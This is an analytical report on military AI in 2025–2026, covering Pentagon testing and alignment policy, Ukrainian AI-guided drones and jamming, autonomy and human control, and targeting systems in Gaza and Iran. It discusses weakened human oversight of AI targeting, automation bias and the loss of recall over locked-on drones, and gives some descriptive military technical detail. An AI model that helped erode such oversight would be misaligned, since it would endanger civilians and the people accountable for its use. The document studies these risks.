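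On 9 January, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that similarly emphasizes speed (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth directed his AI office to arrange with suppliers for troops to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the model does. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 such trials, or ten a day for 30 days, while a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000, or 100 a day. Testers can put thousands of questions to a chatbot overnight, but a drone unit would struggle to fly 100 realistic sorties a day against soldiers with jammers. The testers would also have less than 30 days, since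 engineers need some of that time to connect the model to military networks and secure it. The rule is aimed mainly at general models, but one of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to use AI for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks.

The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. The board can't cancel the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but most AI-specific rules, including the 2020 principles, are department policy. Directive 3000.09 is also department policy, but Hegseth didn't mention it, and it is unclear whether the board could waive the reviews it requires. The strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions.

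Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers", and his list of them includes testing and certification as well as contracting and hiring. He probably meant that testing itself is an obstacle, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though the wording could also mean that officials should remove obstacles *to* testing.

### What "alignment" means here

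Hegseth justified all this by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. For example, a planning program would be badly aligned if its makers trained it to maximise the number of targets hit and it therefore chose easy targets over important ones. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling commanders to accept some behaviour that people did not intend.

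He may have meant only that units shouldn't wait for every office to agree, since elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with each other. The technical meaning seems more likely in a passage about the risks of military AI, but the text is ambiguous.

Hegseth clearly cared about obedience, which is one kind of alignment. He required models to be free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, so a model that refuses a lawful order would count as faulty. He also asked for benchmarks of objectivity, but he set no comparable standard for how well a model carries out the orders it accepts.

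He gave no estimate of either risk, and the balance almost certainly differs between a program that drafts letters and one that proposes targets, because a mistake in a letter is easier to correct.

### The case for speed

Parts of Hegseth's argument are strong. Commercial models improve so fast that one approved after a year of tests may be less reliable than a newer one tested for a month. He also wanted engineers to hear from operators within days and send updates faster than an enemy could adapt. If that works, a system fielded early may catch up with a carefully tested one before a war ends. Delay can kill people too, as it did at Dhahran in 1991, where a fix for Patriot's timing error existed but hadn't reached the battery.

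The Pentagon has also been slow to use weapons that worked. Long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine limited the use of early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam for years, according to *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025). GAO defends testing but recommended in December 2025 that the department bring testers in earlier and test in repeated rounds with regular input from users. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

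The strategy is weaker on how officials would know whether a fast system works. Hegseth said future funding decisions should rest mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects missions. Counting users is easy, but a popular system can be wrong. Measuring the effect on missions would catch more mistakes, provided someone has the staff and independence to do it honestly.

Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which gives up the advantage of testing in peacetime. In his defence, the United States was fighting Iran by early March.

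### The audit of responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, one goal of the effort is to speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they are unsure about. GAO agrees, writing that the department must develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently". The official policy is therefore that safety and usefulness are complementary.

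The audit describes how the chief AI officer lost standing in the department. The officer reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the position under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. Under the department's 64-part plan for responsible AI, from 2022, the chief AI officer provides the guidance, and the services and agencies carry out much of the work.

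In April 2026, 29 of those parts were still unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the rest of the audit. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts and did not expect to fill the others while the department was reorganising it. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

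GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven planned to monitor the system's output continuously after fielding, while three didn't know whether anyone would. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the projects included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

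Ten projects out of at least 378 can't represent the whole department, as GAO warned. The answers date from the summer of 2025, so they can't show the effect of the January strategy. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, and officials blamed other work, including a set of tools for generative AI. More urgent work can cause this kind of neglect even without a race or a hostile minister.

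### The July demonstrations

Hegseth gave his seven leading projects six months, until 9 July 2026, to demonstrate their work with the units that would use it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed the deadline and has not commented on the projects' progress.

At least one project had made progress. ExecutiveGov reported the launch of Agent Network, and at the end of June *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described what was probably the same project. However, a launch does not show that the tool has been demonstrated successfully. Nobody has publicly explained whether technical trouble, paperwork or objections from testers delayed the projects. If testers held them back, the delay suggests that some checks still work.

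### Do weak checks slow adoption?

If troops refuse to use AI that nobody has tested properly, cutting tests may slow the Pentagon down. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) comes close to this conclusion. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities about autonomous drones. He agrees with Hegseth that testing and oversight can be barriers, and that the department should accept more risk in some areas. But he wants it to modernise testing, with clear minimum requirements and teams that attack its own systems. He expects trust to decide how widely the armed forces use AI, and argues that gutting the test office could discourage adoption as well as endanger soldiers.

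Kane and Chaudhry also think many of the old barriers needed to be removed. They object to the 30-day rule because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and then bypass it. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI to its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluation.

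Militaries have limited their use of unreliable weapons before. Submarine captains secretly disconnected the magnetic exploder, and the Air Force restricted Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft. But neither Steckler nor Kane and Chaudhry measured how much weak testing has reduced the use of AI, and the best available figures show its use growing. The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, went from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that it could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Central Command also used AI heavily to choose targets in Iran.

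Office workers may be a poor guide to soldiers, since a bad draft doesn't kill anyone, but the target software shows that people will also adopt AI quickly for dangerous work. Kane and Chaudhry themselves warn of automation bias, because models write fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. An operator who trusts a model too much will not bypass it. Operators can make both mistakes, perhaps trusting a model too much at first and too little after a visible failure, but only too little trust puts pressure on the Pentagon to test.

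Distrust therefore encourages safety only if it tracks reliability fairly closely. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if operators decide what trustworthy means, the Pentagon will measure trustworthiness by adoption and spend more on field trials and performance in bad conditions, but also on making software pleasant to use. Lushenko (2026) points out in *AI, trust, and the war room* that little is known about what makes service members trust AI with strategic decisions.

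### Did reliability decide any purchase?

The Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, is a clear case of tests stopping a weapon. The defence secretary cancelled it in 1985 after further trials showed it was barely better than what the Army already had. Its failures had also helped persuade Congress to create the test office.

The Pentagon's purchase of small drones is the best example among current programmes. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, and after the second one the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The process is quick and rewards drones that perform well, but how much it rewards robustness depends on whether the trials include determined jamming and decoys. A drone could also win without anyone checking how often it attacks the wrong target.

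There seems to be no public case of the Pentagon delaying or cancelling an AI system because it was unreliable. Officials may have done so quietly, since small software projects often end without an announcement. The written criteria are better evidence, and the January strategy makes fast delivery and objectivity, but not reliability, primary criteria for buying AI models. It also requires contracts to permit any lawful use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, its best-known break with an AI supplier, was about the company's limits on use, not how well its model worked.

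### Chinese testing

China publishes very little about how it tests military AI. It has no public counterpart to the American test office's annual reports or to GAO's audits, so outsiders cannot tell how many people do the testing, how long trials last or who can waive them.

The best evidence is indirect and comes from the Chinese journal articles that CSET reviewed. Poor data, one of the obstacles described in those articles, would also make testing harder, because a realistic trial depends on knowing what enemy ships look like and how enemy jammers behave. The Chinese armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have little combat experience to compare with their trials. China also lacks an independent legislature like the one that forced the US Army to deal with the M16's problems.

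None of this shows that China skips tests. Engineers who write that AI is untrustworthy may also insist on longer trials, and their articles are more than two years old, a long time in AI.

If Chinese commanders are holding AI back because they don't trust it, the United States has more time to test than Hegseth thinks. If they are fielding whatever does well in demonstrations, it has less time, but it would face many weapons that don't work. American intelligence agencies may know which is closer to the truth, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

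## Ukraine: jamming, speed and the move to autonomy

Russian and Ukrainian commanders, unlike Chinese ones, can compare their test results with combat every day. Jamming is one of the main reasons their drones miss. A drone that can attack without a radio link avoids this problem but is harder to call off, so jamming creates a trade-off between performance and human control.

### How jamming breaks an attack

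The typical attack drone in this war is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, whose pilot wears goggles showing its camera feed. It needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and one to carry video back. Both must have very little delay, because at 60 km/h a lag of a fifth of a second puts the drone more than three metres ahead of what the pilot sees.

A jammer drowns out a drone's radio link with noise on the same frequency, and it works better as the drone gets closer. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer on a tank is 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal in open air is about 10,000 times stronger at the drone than the pilot's. The jammer disturbs video reception less because the receiver is beside the pilot, but trees and buildings can block the video signal as the drone descends. According to *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*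 (Euromaidan Press, 2025), which summarises a Forbes article, jamming was bringing down at least half of FPV drones before they reached a target.

Terminal guidance software steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen while the video still works. A small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new camera frame, works out how far the object has drifted from the centre, and steers to correct this, all without a radio link. The Kyiv Independent compares this to focus tracking on a decent camera.

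Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one attack second by second. The drone loses its signal several times as it approaches. At 56 seconds the screen shows that the software is waiting for a target. By 62 seconds it has locked on, and the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". In a test outside Kyiv for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the pilot of a drone called the Lupynis selected a moving car, waited for a red flash, and let go of the control stick.

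The Lupynis software steers the drone for the last 500 metres, which takes 30 seconds at 60 km/h. Jamming usually ends an attack by an ordinary FPV drone, but a drone that has locked onto its target keeps going. If jamming cuts the links during those 30 seconds, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if the target turns out to be a car with children in it. Engineers could make the drone break off whenever it loses contact, but then a jammer would protect any tank that carried one, and the guidance would be useless. The loss of control is modest by older standards, since artillery crews can't recall a shell after firing it either.

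### How much the guidance helps

The best-known figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She reports that guidance raises the hit rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Bondar interviewed dozens of military officials and manufacturers, and some of the manufacturers sell this software. Her figures count a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a hit, which is less precise than a pilot aiming for a tank's hatch would want.

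The hit rate of drones without guidance is also unclear. An unnamed Ukrainian official said in 2024 that the rate for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Guidance multiplies hits by between 1.4 and 8, depending on which figures one combines.

The amount of jamming limits how much guidance software can increase hits. If the software is no better than a pilot with a clear picture, it can only save attacks that a broken link would have ruined. If jamming ruins half of all attacks, the software can at most double the number of hits. For a fourfold gain, jamming would have to ruin three-quarters of attacks. Jamming may be that heavy in some sectors, and the software also helps unskilled pilots, but a fourfold gain along the whole front would be surprising.

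Field research is less encouraging than the makers' claims. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, draws on visits to Ukrainian drone regiments and assault units. An experienced officer told Watling that his pilots "would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed", because it made them much less effective against most targets. The exceptions were objects with a regular outline, such as air-defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas. A National Guard drone commander told Forbes that his unit's results were mixed. These officers have less reason than a manufacturer to exaggerate, though skilled pilots may undervalue a tool that makes their skill less important.

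Both views could be right, but under different conditions. In the invented example below, a pilot with good video hits 60% of the time and the software 40%.

| Attacks in which the link fails near the target | Hits with a pilot only | Hits if the software always takes over | Hits if it takes over only when the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 12% | 40% | 44% |

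Always using the software gets fewer hits than a good pilot would when there is little jamming, but more than three times as many when there is a lot. Using it only as a backup works best at every level of jamming, provided the pilot marks the target before losing the picture. Watling's officer described roughly this method. It leaves the pilot in charge whenever the link holds, so the most effective method here keeps more human control than always using the software.

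Any of these rates could soon be out of date. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives Ukrainian figures for GMLRS, an American guided rocket. Nearly 70% hit their targets in 2022, about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025, as Russian air defences and jamming improved. GMLRS rockets use satellite navigation, which a camera-guided drone doesn't need for its final approach, but the enemy can develop countermeasures against cameras too. Bondar found that target-recognition software needs constant new data from the front to stay accurate.

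### Following a target or choosing one

Terminal guidance follows a target that a person has picked, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definitions. Software that selects its own target must also identify which shape in a scene is an enemy vehicle, which is harder.

Some software falls in between, pointing out possible targets and leaving the pilot to choose. Bondar reports that its range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about 1 km, and up to 2 km in good conditions. At that distance, the pilot may see a box around something too small to identify, and automation bias could lead them to approve it without making their own judgement.

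As of late 2026, Ukraine regularly uses drones that follow a chosen target. NPR reported in October that dozens of units had the Lupynis, and a member of its maker's test team said that people select the targets. That claim comes from the company, but Bondar also found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces left attack decisions to people. UNN's Ukrainian news report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* likewise concluded in September 2026 that the technology could not yet fully replace an operator. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

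The share of Ukraine's drones that have AI guidance is harder to establish. The military began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year. Bondar estimated that it wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025), but there seems to be no public figure on whether it met that goal. Ground robots are further behind. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported on 2 December that a Ukrainian brigade had tried AI navigation on a ground robot in combat, and called it a world first.

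Russia also has drones that home in on targets chosen by operators. One of them, the Tyuvik, went into serial production in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*. But Russia has gone further than Ukraine towards letting software choose targets. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator.

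CSIS has published two different judgments on whether Russia has achieved full autonomy. *Defining Autonomy* argues that nobody has, although Russia's V2U drone has come closest. The AI Policy Podcast episode *Unpacking Russian military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses Bondar's claim that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. Definitions may explain part of the difference. *Defining Autonomy* counts a system as fully autonomous only if it plans its own route and chooses how to strike, whereas the American definition of an autonomous weapon would cover a drone that merely picked out a lorry and attacked it. Outsiders also have trouble finding out what happened in a particular attack, because a captured computer may show what the software could do but not whether a person chose the target before launch.

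### Ways to keep the pilot connected

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes several methods that keep a person in control despite jamming, within limits. Jamming would make autonomy unavoidable only if every such method failed or cost too much.

The cheapest way to counter jamming is to change frequency. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and newer digital links switch frequencies automatically. Neither army has enough jammers to cover that whole range along the entire front. But each change requires new hardware and software, and the enemy soon starts looking for the new frequency.

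A relay drone hovering high up can pass signals over hills and buildings. This extends the link's range, but the enemy can still jam the link or shoot down the relay. Some drones instead use SIM cards to connect through Ukraine's commercial mobile networks.

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable avoids jamming altogether. It unwinds a hair-thin glass thread as it flies, giving the pilot clear video and working controls all the way to the target, even inside a building or basement. The pilot can also land the drone beside a road, watch, and take off again when a vehicle appears. In January 2026 the typical range was 15 to 25 km. There have since been reports of 40 to 50 km, and Russia is reportedly trying to reach 65 km.

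The spool adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and is clumsy to fly. The thread catches on trees, so pilots in wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region had to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Price was once a bigger problem. One manufacturer told Molloy that a 500-metre spool cost $1,000 in 2022, or $40,000 for 20 km. Mass production has since made the drones common. Watling adds that pilots have to stay still while they fly, and that the enemy can still find and strike those who use fibre. Giving up control can also protect the operator, because an autonomous drone would let its pilot leave.

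Units can combine these methods. A soldier told Molloy that his unit often sends a fibre-optic drone to destroy the jammer before sending radio-controlled drones. Watling found that ordinary artillery becomes especially useful when a force's heavy jamming disrupts its own drones as well as the enemy's.

Jamming alone therefore does not make autonomy unavoidable, at least within about 25 km of the pilot. It does make human control heavier, slower and more dependent on trained people, and Ukraine is short of people. The case for autonomous software is stronger beyond that range. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 km away without the software. However, drones controlled through fibre-optic cable can now often reach that far.

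### When people are too slow

Even a pilot with a perfect link may not react in time. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large salvoes of Shahed drones. Ukraine intercepted 92% of them in May 2026, according to Molloy, but at that rate 40 out of 500 get through. Russia is also introducing faster models. Ukrainian military intelligence classes the jet-powered Geran-5 as a small cruise missile, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. If a radar detects a drone 30 km away, the crew has ten minutes to react if the drone flies at 180 km/h, but three if it flies at 600 km/h.

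So far, Ukraine has met this threat largely by adding pilots. Interceptor drones cost $1,000 to $5,000 each, and one Ukrainian brigade claims that they now account for a third of the Russian air targets destroyed over the country. A radar crew guides the pilot towards the target. In April 2026 Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was expanding a system that lets pilots fly interceptors from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. An interviewee from a brigade that uses interceptors told Molloy that every manufacturer was working on fully autonomous ones, but "they are not there yet". Interception would be one of the safer uses of autonomy because the target has nobody on board, but software can mistake a crewed aircraft for something else, as it did in the Patriot accidents.

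The number of drones puts similar pressure on attackers. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People still controlled the machines remotely. Bondar found only small experiments with swarms, in which drones would coordinate among themselves. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, hopes full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV forces by 100.

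If one operator supervises that many drones, the operator may have little real control over them. If each drone needs a decision every five minutes, an operator with ten drones has 30 seconds for each decision, and an operator with 100 has three seconds. Bondar also reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. That is a great advantage for an army short of pilots, but Hawley's work on Patriot crews suggests that people with so little training will be bad at noticing when the software is wrong.

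### Must each side match the other's tempo?

Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, thinks the war is turning into a "hyperwar" fought at machine speed. On this view, if Russian software can find and attack a target in seconds while Ukrainian software waits for a person, Ukraine will lose more equipment until it removes the person too. Russia then loses its advantage and looks for another step to automate. Both armies could end up with less control than either wanted. CNAS's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025) describes both sides as intensifying their search for a technological breakthrough.

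Saving seconds matters less in much of the fighting than this argument assumes. The assaults that Watling studied usually take five to ten days. Units spend 24 to 48 hours on each of the first three phases, in which they survey the enemy, cut off supplies and destroy defences. They can stop at any point. Two commanders estimated that they lose 5% to 10% of their force this way, compared with up to 50% in failed assaults that skip these steps. Ukrainian drone operators also see far more targets than they can hit, so choosing targets faster would not help them much. Steckler similarly argues that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of air strikes in the American campaign against Iran but did not bring strategic success.

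Commanders also have reason to limit autonomy for their own soldiers' safety. Most FPV kills happen within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions, where an attack on the wrong target could easily kill Ukrainian troops. Molloy found that there are now so many drones over the front that units have trouble telling friendly ones from enemy ones. If a drone that chose its own targets attacked the troops using it, they would probably stop using it. There are no public figures on how often such attacks have happened, and commanders may limit autonomy as much because the software performs poorly as because they fear fratricide.

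This restraint does not extend to targets far behind enemy lines. A Russian drone that selects the wrong building in Kyiv does not endanger Russian soldiers. Kryzhanivska reports that analysts think Russia's recent daytime attacks with jet-powered drones are partly meant to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later use. If so, Russia is developing these systems where civilians bear most of the risk from the systems' mistakes.

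### What combat rewards

When a weapon misses, both armies improve it much faster than the US Navy fixed its torpedoes. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov identified a Russian fibre-optic drone on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians had their own version a week later, helped by earlier experiments. Makers of long-range drones introduce major changes every four to six weeks. One reason for this speed is that a drone pilot can often see a miss on video, while a submarine captain had to guess why his torpedo had not exploded.

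Neither army gets such quick feedback about attacks that it should have called off. The hit rates quoted here don't measure how often drones struck the wrong target or how often a pilot stopped an attack in time. Terminal guidance can make wrong strikes harder to detect, because a pilot who has lost the video does not see the last seconds of the attack. Unless another drone is filming, an army could record a burnt-out tractor as a military lorry.

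Fibre-optic drones give pilots better control than any radio link, but armies adopted them because they get past jamming. If software-guided drones without a cable become as accurate and cost less, units will have a strong military reason to switch, even though their pilots could no longer call off an attack.

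## Recent wars: immature systems under pressure

Ukraine buys drones quickly and finds out in combat which ones work. Russia, Israel and the United States have also used immature systems in recent wars, though they did not always have to.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a tracked, armoured Russian robot that soldiers operate by radio. It carries a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. Russia tested it in Syria, and in June 2018 a researcher from a Defence Ministry institute described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Operators were supposed to control the robot from several kilometres away, but among low buildings the radio link reached only about 300 to 500 metres. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon sometimes failed to fire, the running gear broke down, and the robot could not shoot accurately on the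 move.

A test on any training ground with a few houses would have revealed the radio problem. Russia was in no great hurry, since its side was winning in Syria by 2018. Russian officials openly described the war as a chance to test weapons. The faults mostly hurt the Russian force itself, and there were no reports of the robot shooting anyone by mistake.

The manufacturer said it had fixed the Uran-9's main faults. The Russian army accepted the robot in early 2019 and used it in exercises, but there has been little sign of it in Ukraine, where Russia needs ground robots far more than it did in Syria. Commanders may not trust it, or they may think a large, expensive robot wouldn't last long among so many drones.

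### Ukraine's shortcuts

After the 2022 invasion, Ukraine let drone makers skip most of the state trials that new weapons used to go through. A maker now needs a stock number and a shorter check that the drone performs as documented. Officials say the process, which once took a year or more, can now take weeks.

Units then do much of the remaining testing. They report faults directly to the factory and can order drones through an online market run by Brave1, a government technology programme. They pay partly with points earned for strikes confirmed on video, so they soon stop ordering a drone that keeps missing.

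Several American drones did badly in Ukraine. Skydio, a California company, sent hundreds of small reconnaissance drones, and Russian jamming cut their links or threw them off course. The US Army had chosen a Skydio model for its own troops in 2022, after a competition that evidently did not include jamming on the Russian scale. In 2024 Skydio's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that American drones in general had a poor reputation in Ukraine, and the company used Ukrainian advice to design a new model. The Journal later reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024, after some crashed or missed their targets.

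William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, described similar trouble with a precision weapon the United States had rushed to Ukraine. It failed because of jamming, dirt and unsuitable tactics, and he said soldiers fighting for their lives will try such a weapon about three times and then throw it aside.

Ukraine's own products have failed too. In late 2024 soldiers complained that new 120 mm mortar rounds didn't explode or got stuck in the tube, and the Defence Ministry withdrew a reported 100,000 of them within weeks. The US Army took more than two years to fix the problems caused by a poor choice of powder for the M16. Ukraine responded much faster, but only after it had sent the rounds to the front.

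### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel used two targeting programs on a large scale after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, describes both as aids to high-precision targeting. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published a very different account of Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, based on what six Israeli intelligence officers told him.

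According to these officers, Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Officers could then treat its output almost as an order. They often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. The army reportedly accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect and often attacked suspects at home.

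The sample of 400 names was large enough for the army to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. But if Lavender was wrong about 10% of 37,000 people, it marked 3,700 who did not belong on the list, and the sample could not identify them. Finding them would have required properly reviewing every case, which at ten minutes a name would have taken about 39 officers four weeks.

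The 90% figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender's developers trained it partly on data about employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider fighters.

The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, because an officer can spend only 20 seconds on a check and still satisfy a rule that requires one. But the error rate and the checking times come from anonymous testimony, and no outside investigator seems to have had access to the program or its records. There is also no public sign that the army corrected or withdrew either system, and Palestinian civilians suffered the results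 of any mistakes.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven helped planners identify the most important targets and choose weapons to strike them. Planners can set up a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Anthropic's language model Claude is one component of Maven, according to Defense One (2026).

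Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. That was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty reviewers sharing the targets around the clock would have almost half an hour for each, so this pace need not mean careless work. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book that puts Maven's later pace at 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave the same reviewers less than six minutes for each. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

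There is little public evidence of how well anyone had tested the combination. Maven's image recognition was right about 60% of the time in 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to figures in Air Force Times. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which language models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Neither figure is a good guide to the 2026 system, because the technology has improved since and a model that searches intelligence reports does a different job from one that answers from memory.

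### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other death counts range from about 150 to more than 180.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website, but American databases still listed the building as military. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the computer systems did not share information.

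Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases also contained more general warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of his sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

Experts commissioned by the United Nations found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in another strike the same day, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) said the Minab attack violated the laws of war, whether or not anyone had meant to hit a school, because the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

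### What investigators know about AI's part

A preliminary American inquiry found that the United States was responsible for the strike on a school in Iran and that outdated information led to the mistake. Investigators considered whether AI models or other software were to blame, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that Claude does not create targets directly but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Semafor's sources also blamed people.

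Other accounts give AI a larger role. O'Connor cites media reports that list excessive reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. All these accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame an old database rather than a system they have just adopted. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked whether AI had been involved (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

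Nobody has established publicly whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, moved it up the list, or displayed it after people had chosen it. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to lists of targets selected before the war, which makes the last possibility more plausible. It is also unclear whether anyone skipped a check because the software seemed to have done it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

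AI may have contributed to the strike on the school, even if it did not choose the target, by letting planners prepare so many strikes so quickly. Faster planning doesn't make an old database more accurate. If the number of strikes grows tenfold and the number of staff checking addresses stays the same, each address gets a tenth of the attention. The reports do not show that this happened in Minab, but they are reasonably consistent with it.

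### When urgency overrides testing

Four conditions seem likely to make an armed force rush an immature system into use: its state's survival is at stake, the system is cheap and expendable, feedback is fast, and the errors harm other people.

| | Uran-9 in Syria | New drones in Ukraine | Lavender and Gospel in Gaza | Maven in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at stake | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
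| Cheap and expendable | No | Yes | The software makes each extra target cheap | The software makes each extra target cheap |
| Fast feedback | On breakdowns | On misses and breakdowns | Little sign of it on wrong targets | On hits, much less on wrong targets |
| Who mainly bore the errors | The Russian force | Ukrainian troops | Palestinian civilians | Iranian civilians |
| Correction | Repairs within about a year | Days to months | None known | Changes reported after seven months |

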